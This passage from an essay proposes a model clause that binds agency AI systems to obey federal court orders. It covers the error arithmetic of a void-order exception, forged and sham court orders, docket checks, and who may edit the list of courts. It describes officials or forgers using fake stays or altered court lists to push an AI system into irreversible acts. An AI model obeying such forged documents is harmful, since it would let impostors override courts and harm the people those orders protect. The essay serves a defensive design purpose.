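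The presumption is the best of the four because a court can correct the mistakes that result from it, while "competent jurisdiction" lets the agency make mistakes that a court may learn about too late. Someone who thinks that courts regularly exceed their jurisdiction, and that higher courts are slow to correct them, could reasonably disagree.

### What an exception for void orders would do

Adding an exception for void orders could lead the system to disregard more valid orders than void ones. Under such an exception, a reviewer, either a lawyer or the AI system, would examine each order, and the system would disregard those the reviewer found void. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 orders are void and that the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time about both void and valid orders. The reviewer would correctly identify 18 void orders but would also call 98 of the 980 valid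 orders void. The system would disregard 116 orders, and 84 percent of them would be valid.

The table varies both assumptions. All the figures are invented.

| Void orders per 1,000 | Reviewer's accuracy | Void orders disregarded | Valid orders disregarded | Valid share of those disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 96% |
| 5 | 99% | 4.95 | 9.95 | 67% |
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 84% |
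| 20 | 98% | 19.6 | 19.6 | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 9 | 8% |

Let *s* be the share of orders that are void and *a* the reviewer's accuracy. The system correctly disregards *s* × *a* of all orders and wrongly disregards (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*). The correct disregards outnumber the wrong ones only if *a* is greater than 1 − *s*. If 2 percent of orders are void, the reviewer has to be right more than 98 percent of the time. Below that level, the exception causes more mistakes than obeying every order would.

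Counting mistakes treats them as equally bad. If defying a valid order does *h* units of harm and obeying a void one does *d*, the exception reduces harm only if

*a* / (1 − *a*) > (*h* / *d*) × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

If 2 percent of orders are void and *h* is 19 times *d*, the ratio used earlier for sending someone to a foreign prison, the reviewer needs to be about 99.9 percent accurate. AI systems may become that good at legal analysis, but proving it would be hard. To be 95 percent confident that a reviewer wrongly rejects fewer than one in 1,000 valid orders, testers would need to see it review about 3,000 valid orders without rejecting any.

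The best reply is that officials would object only to doubtful orders, so only those would be reviewed, and a larger share of them would be void. Suppose officials object to 100 of the 1,000 orders, including all 20 void ones. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time would then disregard 18 void orders and 8 valid ones, which looks much better than the result of reviewing all 1,000.

But doubtful orders are also harder to judge. If accuracy on them falls to 70 percent, the reviewer disregards 14 void orders and 24 valid ones. The exception would also give officials a reason to object more often, since each objection would be a chance to escape an order. If they objected to 500 orders, even the reviewer with 90 percent accuracy would disregard 48 valid ones. A reviewer who works for the agency may also err mostly in the agency's favour, which would increase the number of valid orders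 disregarded.

The figures do support a very narrow exception that requires no judgment. If the Tax Court issued an order in a dispute about grazing licences, a system could tell almost without error, from a table of what each court does, that the Tax Court does not hear such disputes.

### A model clause

The following draft uses the list and the presumption. It is a starting point for a statute, a contract or a developer's rules, and several parts are open to dispute.

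1. The system must not help anyone disobey a binding order. It may help the agency comply, appeal, seek a stay, ask the court what the order means, or argue in court that the order is void.
2. An order is binding if a listed court issued it, it commands the agency or the agency's officers, it has no defect on its face, and it concerns a kind of case that the list assigns to that court. If the last two points are in doubt, the order is binding. A judgment that sets aside an agency's rule or decision counts as an order not to apply it.
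3. The listed courts are all federal courts whose judges hold office during good behaviour; the district courts of Guam, the Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands; the Court of Federal Claims; the Tax Court; the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims; and the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Orders of magistrate and bankruptcy judges count as orders of their district courts.
4. An order binds from the time the agency or the system learns of it. It stops binding when it expires, or when a ruling of the issuing court or a reviewing court that suspends it or sets it aside takes effect. If a court changes the order, the system follows the changed version.
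5. If anyone claims that an order is void, the system treats it as binding until a court with power to decide the claim accepts it. The opinion of an official, the Attorney General or the system itself is not enough.
6. An order from any other court, or from a state agency, is binding if federal law tells the agency to honour orders of that kind, or if the order remains in force after removal to federal court. The system sends all others to the agency's lawyers. If one of them forbids an act that nobody can undo, the system delays the act for up to three working days, unless the order concerns a person in federal custody.
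7. The system must not help anyone violate an executive tribunal's decision if a statute makes the decision final or bans an act because of it. If only a regulation makes the decision binding, the system follows it until someone produces a document that lawfully changes it. A binding order from a court prevails over any tribunal's decision.
8. If the system cannot tell whether an order covers an act, it holds back any act that nobody can undo and asks the agency's lawyers to get an answer from the court.

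#### Disobedience and legal challenges

Part 1 covers orders to act as well as orders to stop. Joun's order required the Department of Education to restore grants, so a system that stopped work would have left the department in breach. This clause would also bar an official from using the system to plan how to avoid the payments.

The constraint needs a list of permitted help as well as a prohibition. Without the list, a cautious system might refuse to draft an appeal because it would have to argue that the judge was wrong. Part 1 bars the system from helping an agency defy a subpoena in order to obtain an appeal. A designer who thinks this too strict could add: "The system may help prepare a refusal to disclose information while a timely request for a stay is pending." This exception addresses the concern in *Maness* that an appeal cannot undo some disclosures, but an agency could use it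 to delay.

#### The agency as addressee

Part 2 depends on whether the order binds the agency, so the system doesn't have to answer the questions about vendors and about software as an "agent". Part 2 also excludes general orders such as Chief Judge Evans's rule about courthouse arrests in Cook County.

The sentence about judgments that set aside a rule or decision is more contentious. Such a judgment removes the legal effect of the agency's action but does not always contain a command, so an agency that carries on may say it has not disobeyed any order. Without this sentence, a system could have kept applying the medical research guidance that Judge Young set aside, even though the Supreme Court left that part of his ruling in force.

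The government has argued that courts may set aside an agency's action only for the people who sued, and *CASA* did not decide this for cases under the Administrative Procedure Act. A narrower constraint could read, "A judgment that sets aside an agency's rule or decision counts as an order not to apply it to the parties." The broader wording is better for a system that must act before the question is settled, because a judge who intends to protect only the parties can say so in the order.

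The clause does not cover bare declarations. A designer could include them by adding, "A declaration that the agency is acting unlawfully counts as an order to stop." This would have helped the detainees in Judge Sykes's case in December 2025. But it would also turn declarations into something like the class-wide injunctions that Congress had barred in that case, which seems too much for a software rule to do.

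#### The list and the state of the order

Part 3 follows the earlier tests for contempt power and executive revision. The list could end with "and any other federal tribunal that can punish contempt and whose judgments no executive official can revise". That wording would cover a new court immediately, but it would let officials argue about the test during a task. The local courts of the District of Columbia fall under part 6 with the state courts they resemble, though a designer could defend listing them in part 3.

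Under part 4, a ruling counts only once it takes effect, which for an appeals court is ordinarily when it issues its mandate. The alternative wording, "until a higher court announces that it has set the order aside", is easier to apply but would sometimes treat an order as no longer binding several weeks too early.

Part 4 also treats the system's own receipt of an order as notice, though Rule 65 does not clearly settle whether it counts. Starting notice only when a lawyer confirms the order could reduce the risk from forgeries, but it would leave a gap in a nighttime emergency before a lawyer could respond. The system should therefore at least delay irreversible acts while it authenticates the document.

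#### Who hears a claim that the order is void

Part 5 is the most disputed, because Baude's theory would let the President disregard some of the orders it protects. A version closer to his view would read: "The order stops binding if the Attorney General publishes a signed opinion that the court lacked jurisdiction." To limit abuse, it could also require the agency to first ask a court for relief and wait a fixed number of days. Even then, the agency's side would make the final decision, and the arithmetic gives little reason to trust a reviewer in that position.

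Another possible rule, adapted from the random panel that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, is "A panel of three district judges, chosen at random, decides any claim that the order is void." This would partly meet Baude's complaint that a court should not settle its own jurisdiction, and the agency would still have to obey the order while the panel decides. Only Congress could create such a panel, and it might be slower than an emergency request to an appeals court, an option that already exists.

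A smaller change would add the narrow exceptions recognised in the contempt cases: "The order does not bind if the court's claim to jurisdiction is frivolous and the agency has sought relief but cannot get a ruling in time." The law supports something like this. But officials would have to persuade the system that the court's claim is frivolous, and officials who want to disobey an order tend to think so too readily. It seems better to leave this exception to people who are willing to use it under their own names.

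#### State orders

Federal consent resolves the easier half of part 6, which includes garnishments and divorce orders. For these uses, the agency should attach the list of tribunals and the rules for each kind of payment.

Without consent, the system refers the order to the agency's lawyers. This respects *McClung* and *Tarble* and lets the agency give the kind of reply *Ableman* required. The three-day delay applies to injunctions, where the law is less settled. It gives the agency time to remove the case or ask for a ruling, without giving a state judge lasting control of a federal programme.

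The government would probably object even to three days. It might prefer the wording "An order from a state court does not bind the system unless a federal statute says that it does." This wording is simpler and may be closer to the law, but it would let a system demolish a building the same morning a state judge forbade it, before any federal judge could decide who was right. It would also need an exception for state orders that stay in force after a case is removed to federal court. Section 1450 already covers those orders, but a system might not recognise it as federal consent.

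#### Executive tribunals

Part 7 puts tribunals below courts and keeps the earlier distinction between decisions based on a statute and those based only on a regulation. The strict rule would apply to statutory decisions, such as the finding that protected Abrego Garcia. An immigration judge's release order would fall under the softer rule, so the system would stop following it when the Department of Homeland Security filed a valid automatic stay.

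A stricter alternative would treat executive tribunals like courts: "The system must not help anyone violate an executive tribunal's decision." This would protect more people, but it would also make the system resist the Attorney General's lawful power to overrule immigration judges. A narrower alternative would leave tribunals out of the hard constraint and rely on the agency's ordinary instructions. This would be easier to administer, but a system following those instructions might have helped deport Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in 2025, despite an immigration judge's order barring his removal there.

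## Forged orders and changes to the list of courts

A system that follows the model clause obeys any order that appears to be properly issued by a court on its list. Anyone who can forge such an order or change the list therefore gains some control over the agency's work.

### Forged orders and fake demands

In 2016 Google removed a web page about a company called MergeworthRX from its search results after receiving a purported Miami court judgment that declared the page libellous. The case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and the company had never sued the reporter named in the judgment. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, found more than 90 apparent forgeries among documents sent to Google and other internet companies, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*. He also found about 700 orders that seemed genuine,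 or roughly eight for every apparent forgery. A federal agency should see a much lower rate of forgery, because its lawyers usually take part in the case that produces an order against it.

Volokh also found over 30 cases in which someone had apparently sued an invented defendant, who "admitted" the libel so that a judge would sign an order. Those orders were authentic. A federal payroll office would normally have to honour a garnishment order obtained in a similar way until the issuing court discovered the fraud.

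Forged orders freed two convicted murderers in Florida in 2013. The papers included motions in a prosecutor's name to correct "illegal" sentences and orders in Judge Belvin Perry's name granting them, according to ABA Journal's *Prison releases 2 convicted murderers after forged court documents reduce their sentences*. The county clerk's office handled thousands of pages a day and had no way to check whether they were authentic. "We're kind of like the post office," its spokeswoman said, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida hunts for convicted killers who used forged papers to escape prison*. After police caught the men, Perry required the clerk to confirm every change of sentence with the judge or the judge's assistant, according to WUSF's *Seven Inmates Used Forged Papers in Escape Attempts* (2013).

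A forged document can also lift a real order. In 2021 the federal district court in Chicago restricted Walter Brzowski's right to file new lawsuits. An indictment alleges that he later filed a "notice" that the restrictions had ended and attached an order with a judge's forged signature (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Federal Indictment Charges Man with Forging Signatures*). In Indiana, prosecutors accuse Joshua Culver of trying to end his criminal case with a fake Supreme Court dismissal that carried Chief Justice Roberts's signature and a counterfeit seal (WRGA, *Man accused of using fake Chief Justice Roberts signature*, 2026). Under the model clause, a convincing fake stay would free an AI system from an order just as a real one would. The system should therefore keep following the original order until it has authenticated the stay.

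Companies have also given out customers' data in response to fake legal demands. Police can make an "emergency data request", which asks a company for information immediately, without the usual review. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government email accounts and using the urgency to cut short any checks. Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops* reports that Charter Communications, an internet provider, gave out a New York gamer's name, home address and phone numbers within minutes of receiving a forged email from a supposed Florida police officer. ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account on its portal for police requests,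 although nobody used the account to make a request. So a government email address or an account on an official portal doesn't prove that a demand is genuine.

### Checking an order against the docket

Every federal case has a docket, the court's numbered list of everything that the parties file and the judge decides. Courts keep dockets in an electronic system called CM/ECF, and the public can read most of them through a related service, PACER. An AI system could check an order in five steps:

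1. Find the case through the court's own website, not through a link in the document, and confirm that the parties match.
2. Find the order and confirm that the court entered it. According to the indictment in U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Walter Brzowski*, his forged order was entry 181 on a real docket. It was there because he had filed it himself.
3. Compare the full text. In India, someone added a paragraph reading "interim stay granted" to a real order in which the court had granted no stay, according to Chatterjee, in *Delhi High Court directs police inquiry into fabrication of court order*.
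4. Read the later entries, and the appeals court's docket, for anything that has changed or suspended the order.
5. If the order is missing, have someone call the clerk's office on its published number. One hacking group kept a video of a call in which a company's employee tried to verify a fake subpoena, TechSpot reported. If the number comes from the document, the forger may answer.

The docket could also be compromised. In August 2025, the federal judiciary disclosed "escalated cyberattacks" on its case management system, CM/ECF (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System*). The announcement was about protecting confidential documents and did not mention any altered orders. But courts also post their orders on CM/ECF, which KION reported is a patchwork of systems controlled by different courts. An intruder who could write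 to one of those systems might add a false order or delete a real one. Before an irreversible action, it would be safer to check the order against the docket and confirm it with the clerk.

The breach also made sealed orders, which courts keep secret, harder to check. By late September, more than 20 federal courts had blocked electronic access to sealed documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The federal court in eastern Virginia required lawyers to file sealed documents on paper, as *Federal Courts Issue Orders Regarding Sealed Documents Following Cyberattack* notes. An AI system could therefore have a genuine sealed order that it cannot find on any docket.

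Volokh wants courts that use sealed orders to let anyone with a copy confirm that it matches the original. Courts could do this with digital signatures. The court's computer would use a secret key to generate a code from the text of each order, and anyone with the order could check the code using a matching public key. If someone changed a single word, the check would fail. But a digital signature cannot show whether the court has since lifted the order, and it would be worthless if an intruder stole the secret key.

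An oral order may have no written record to check it against. On the night of the deportation flights, Judge Boasberg's written order came about 40 minutes after his oral one, and a missing docket entry during that time would not have shown that the oral order was false. The system should accept an oral order on the word of an agency lawyer who attended the hearing, since the lawyer has little reason to invent an order against the agency. It should not accept the same lawyer's word that an order on the docket is fake.

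### What to do during the check

The system should avoid any irreversible act that depends on whether the document is genuine. If the document forbids deportations, the system holds them back. If it orders the release of a prisoner or private records, the system waits for confirmation. Meanwhile it can continue with work that can be reversed.

The wait should usually be short. Prosecutors allege that two parents suing Riverside County, California, filed a forged federal order on April 21, 2026, requiring the county to return their children. The judge confirmed the forgery two days later, according to *Mexican National, Girlfriend Charged with Allegedly Forging Judge's Signature* (2026). The three working days that the model clause allows for some state orders would be a reasonable limit here. A second unconfirmed document in the same dispute should not restart the wait, or a forger could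 halt a programme indefinitely by sending a new one every few days.

Benefit payments are harder because waiting also does harm. The agency may never recover money it has sent, but a family that misses a payment may not be able to pay its rent. If the docket shows no such order and the clerk knows of none, the system should pay on the due date.

### Sham courts

Some orders are authentic but come from groups with no legal authority to act as courts. In the 1990s, anti-government groups across the United States held "common law courts", which they believed ordinary people could convene without a statute. The Montana Freemen, who held off the FBI for 81 days in 1996, had issued writs and filed liens against local officials. In 2018 a Colorado judge sentenced Bruce Doucette, who called himself a superior court judge, to 38 years in prison for his part in a campaign of threats and false legal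 claims against officials.

Checking a sham court's records would not expose it, since the court did issue the order. A closed list excludes sham courts because no statute created them. But a sham court can call itself a "United States District Court", so the list should also record each court's founding statute and official web address.

The functional test, based on contempt power and judgments that no executive official can revise, is easier to fool. A sham court may claim to punish contempt and appoint its own "marshals", and no executive official can revise its judgments, because they are not legally judgments. The test works only if it requires these powers to come from a statute or constitution. A lawyer would assume this requirement, but the designers would have to state it explicitly for an AI system. Otherwise, the system might interrupt a task to consider a sham court's long argument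 for its own authority, such as one based on Magna Carta.

A lien needs different treatment because it is a claim on someone's property, not an order. Offices that record liens often have to accept papers that look complete. In 2008 Congress made it a crime to file a false lien against a federal judge or officer over their official duties. The constraint would not apply to a false lien, but an AI system reviewing an official's finances could still mistake one for a real debt.

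### When Congress changes the courts

Congress can create or abolish any federal court below the Supreme Court. In February 1801, weeks before Thomas Jefferson took office, his opponents in Congress passed a law creating new circuit courts with 16 judgeships. Jefferson's allies repealed the law in March 1802, and the courts closed that July. Congress also rescheduled the Supreme Court's terms, so the justices did not meet again until February 1803.

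*Stuart v. Laird* (1803) concerned a judgment that John Laird had won in one of the abolished courts. Congress had moved the case to another court, where Hugh Stuart argued that the transfer was invalid. The Supreme Court held that Congress could "transfer a cause from one such tribunal to another". It did not address whether Congress could remove judges with life tenure by abolishing their courts.

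Congress took more care over the judges when it abolished the Commerce Court, which had opened in 1911 to review decisions about railway rates. When the court closed at the end of 1913, its remaining judges stayed on as circuit judges and its cases went to the district courts.

An AI system would have misread both reforms if it had deleted a court from its list and then ignored that court's past orders. Laird's judgment still bound Stuart after the court that issued it closed. When a court closes, its entry should stay on the list with the closing date and the name of the court that took over its cases.

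The list also has to keep up with new names. For example, the Claims Court became the Court of Federal Claims in 1992. A language model's knowledge stops at some date before the model's release, so the list should be a separate file that someone can update without retraining the model. Each change should cite an enacted statute and its effective date, and no official's message or news report should be enough. A delay of a few weeks would usually be tolerable because Congress rarely creates courts. In the meantime, the model clause would send a new court's order to the agency's lawyers.

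### Who may edit the list

Someone has to make these changes, and each candidate could misuse the power.

| Editor | Possible misuse | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Remove a court that has just ruled against it | Very little, if nobody outside sees the change |
| The developer | Remove a court where someone is suing the company, or give in to pressure from a government customer | Contract terms, and publication of the list |
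| The judiciary | List powers that Congress never gave its courts | Congress, which can answer with a statute |
| Congress | Drop a court from the list but leave it open, so that software ignores orders that officials must obey | A public vote, a possible veto and constitutional challenges |

The agency is the worst choice to maintain the list of courts because it is often the party an order restrains. A developer is more distant from these disputes, but a single update to its list could change the behaviour of systems at many agencies. The judiciary knows the most about its own courts, but the executive would probably object to judges controlling its software. Congress has the best claim to write the list because it creates the courts, but it is too slow to keep a data file up to date.

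These jobs could be divided. Congress would define the list by statute. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, part of the judiciary, would keep the file, and the National Archives, an executive agency that publishes new laws, would have to approve each change. Developers would install the file unaltered, and agencies could only read it. Neither the judiciary nor the executive could then change the list alone, though the executive could obstruct the addition of a new court by refusing approval. That seems less dangerous than letting the executive remove a court, because existing courts would stay on the list and the new court could still punish officials who disobeyed it.

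Adding a court to the list can be as dangerous as removing one. The file has to record which courts can review which others, and a false entry there could release an agency from every injunction against it.

### A "Court of Executive Review"

Suppose the President signs an executive order creating a "Court of Executive Review" to hear the government's complaints about injunctions. Its three judges serve for life. The executive order bars all officials from revising the judges' decisions and gives the judges power to punish contempt. A week later, the new body issues an order lifting a district judge's injunction against cancelling several hundred grants, and an official asks the AI system to send the cancellation notices.

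1. The system checks whether the document is authentic. It is, because the new body has a government website with a docket, and the order is on it.
2. The system looks for the body on its list and does not find it. If the agency could edit the list, the official could add the body in a minute.
3. If the system uses the functional test instead, it has to look for a statute. This body has only an executive order, which the President could revoke tomorrow.
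4. The system also checks whether the body can review the judge who issued the injunction. Even the Tax Court, which is on the list, could not lift that injunction.
5. The injunction still binds the agency. The system declines to send the notices and offers to help draft a request for a stay from the court of appeals.

In 1862 Abraham Lincoln set up a provisional court in Louisiana by executive order, and the Supreme Court later upheld its authority. The official might cite that court as a precedent, but it does not justify lifting an injunction issued by a federal court that is open. Lincoln's court operated in territory that the Union army had occupied during a war, where the ordinary federal courts had stopped working.

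The case would be harder if a statute created the same body, because the custodians might have to list it. But if its judges were executive officials, its power to lift a federal court's injunction would conflict with the principle from *Hayburn's Case* that executive officers may not revise courts' judgments. The custodians should then leave that power out of the file until a court upheld it.

### A statute that takes away jurisdiction

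Congress has more power over a district court than the President does. Suppose a judge has forbidden an agency to close a programme that funds 300 rural clinics. On June 10, while the injunction is in force, the President signs a statute that removes district courts' jurisdiction over all cases about the programme, including pending ones. The clinics argue that the statute is unconstitutional. An official tells the AI system that the injunction is no longer in effect and asks it to send the closure letters.

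1. The custodians record the statute in the list, but only for orders issued after June 10. If they applied the change to earlier orders, the model clause would stop covering the injunction, because it covers only the kinds of case that the list assigns to each court. A routine data update would then have settled the constitutional dispute.
2. The system checks what the statute does to existing injunctions. This one removes jurisdiction but doesn't expressly suspend or end any order, so the system holds the letters.
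3. The agency asks the judge to dismiss the case and lift the injunction. The judge can rule on this request even if the statute is valid, because a court has power to decide whether it has jurisdiction. The agency can also ask the court of appeals for a stay.
4. If the judge upholds the statute and lifts the injunction, the system sends the letters. If the judge strikes the statute down, the injunction stays in force while the agency appeals.

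The system could not safely predict the result. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869), the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal it had already heard because Congress had repealed its jurisdiction. Three years later, in *United States v. Klein*, the Court refused to follow a statute that required courts to dismiss certain claims by people the President had pardoned. In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), the Court upheld a statute ending lawsuits over one piece of land in Michigan, but no majority agreed on the reason.

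The official's best precedent is a dispute over a bridge across the Ohio River at Wheeling. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that the bridge obstructed steamboats and had to be raised or removed, but Congress then declared it lawful. After a storm destroyed the bridge in 1854, a justice forbade the company to rebuild it, but it did so anyway. In 1856 a divided Court held that the statute had removed the basis for the injunction and declined to punish the company. But Congress had changed the law on whether the bridge could stand, not the courts' power to hear the case. The company also took the risk that the justices would disagree that the statute allowed it to rebuild.

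Congress can suspend an injunction more directly. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, a prison system can ask a judge to end an injunction about prison conditions. If the judge does not rule within 30 days, the statute suspends the injunction until the judge rules, although the judge can postpone the suspension by up to 60 days. The Supreme Court upheld the provision in *Miller v. French* (2000) but did not decide whether the time limit could be too short for due process in some cases.

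Under the model clause, an order stops binding only through expiry or a court ruling, so an AI system at the federal Bureau of Prisons would keep following an injunction that Congress had suspended. Part 4 therefore needs another exception: "An order also stops binding while a statute expressly suspends it because of an event or date that the docket confirms." The system could apply this by counting days. If a court blocked the suspension, the system would have to follow the injunction again.
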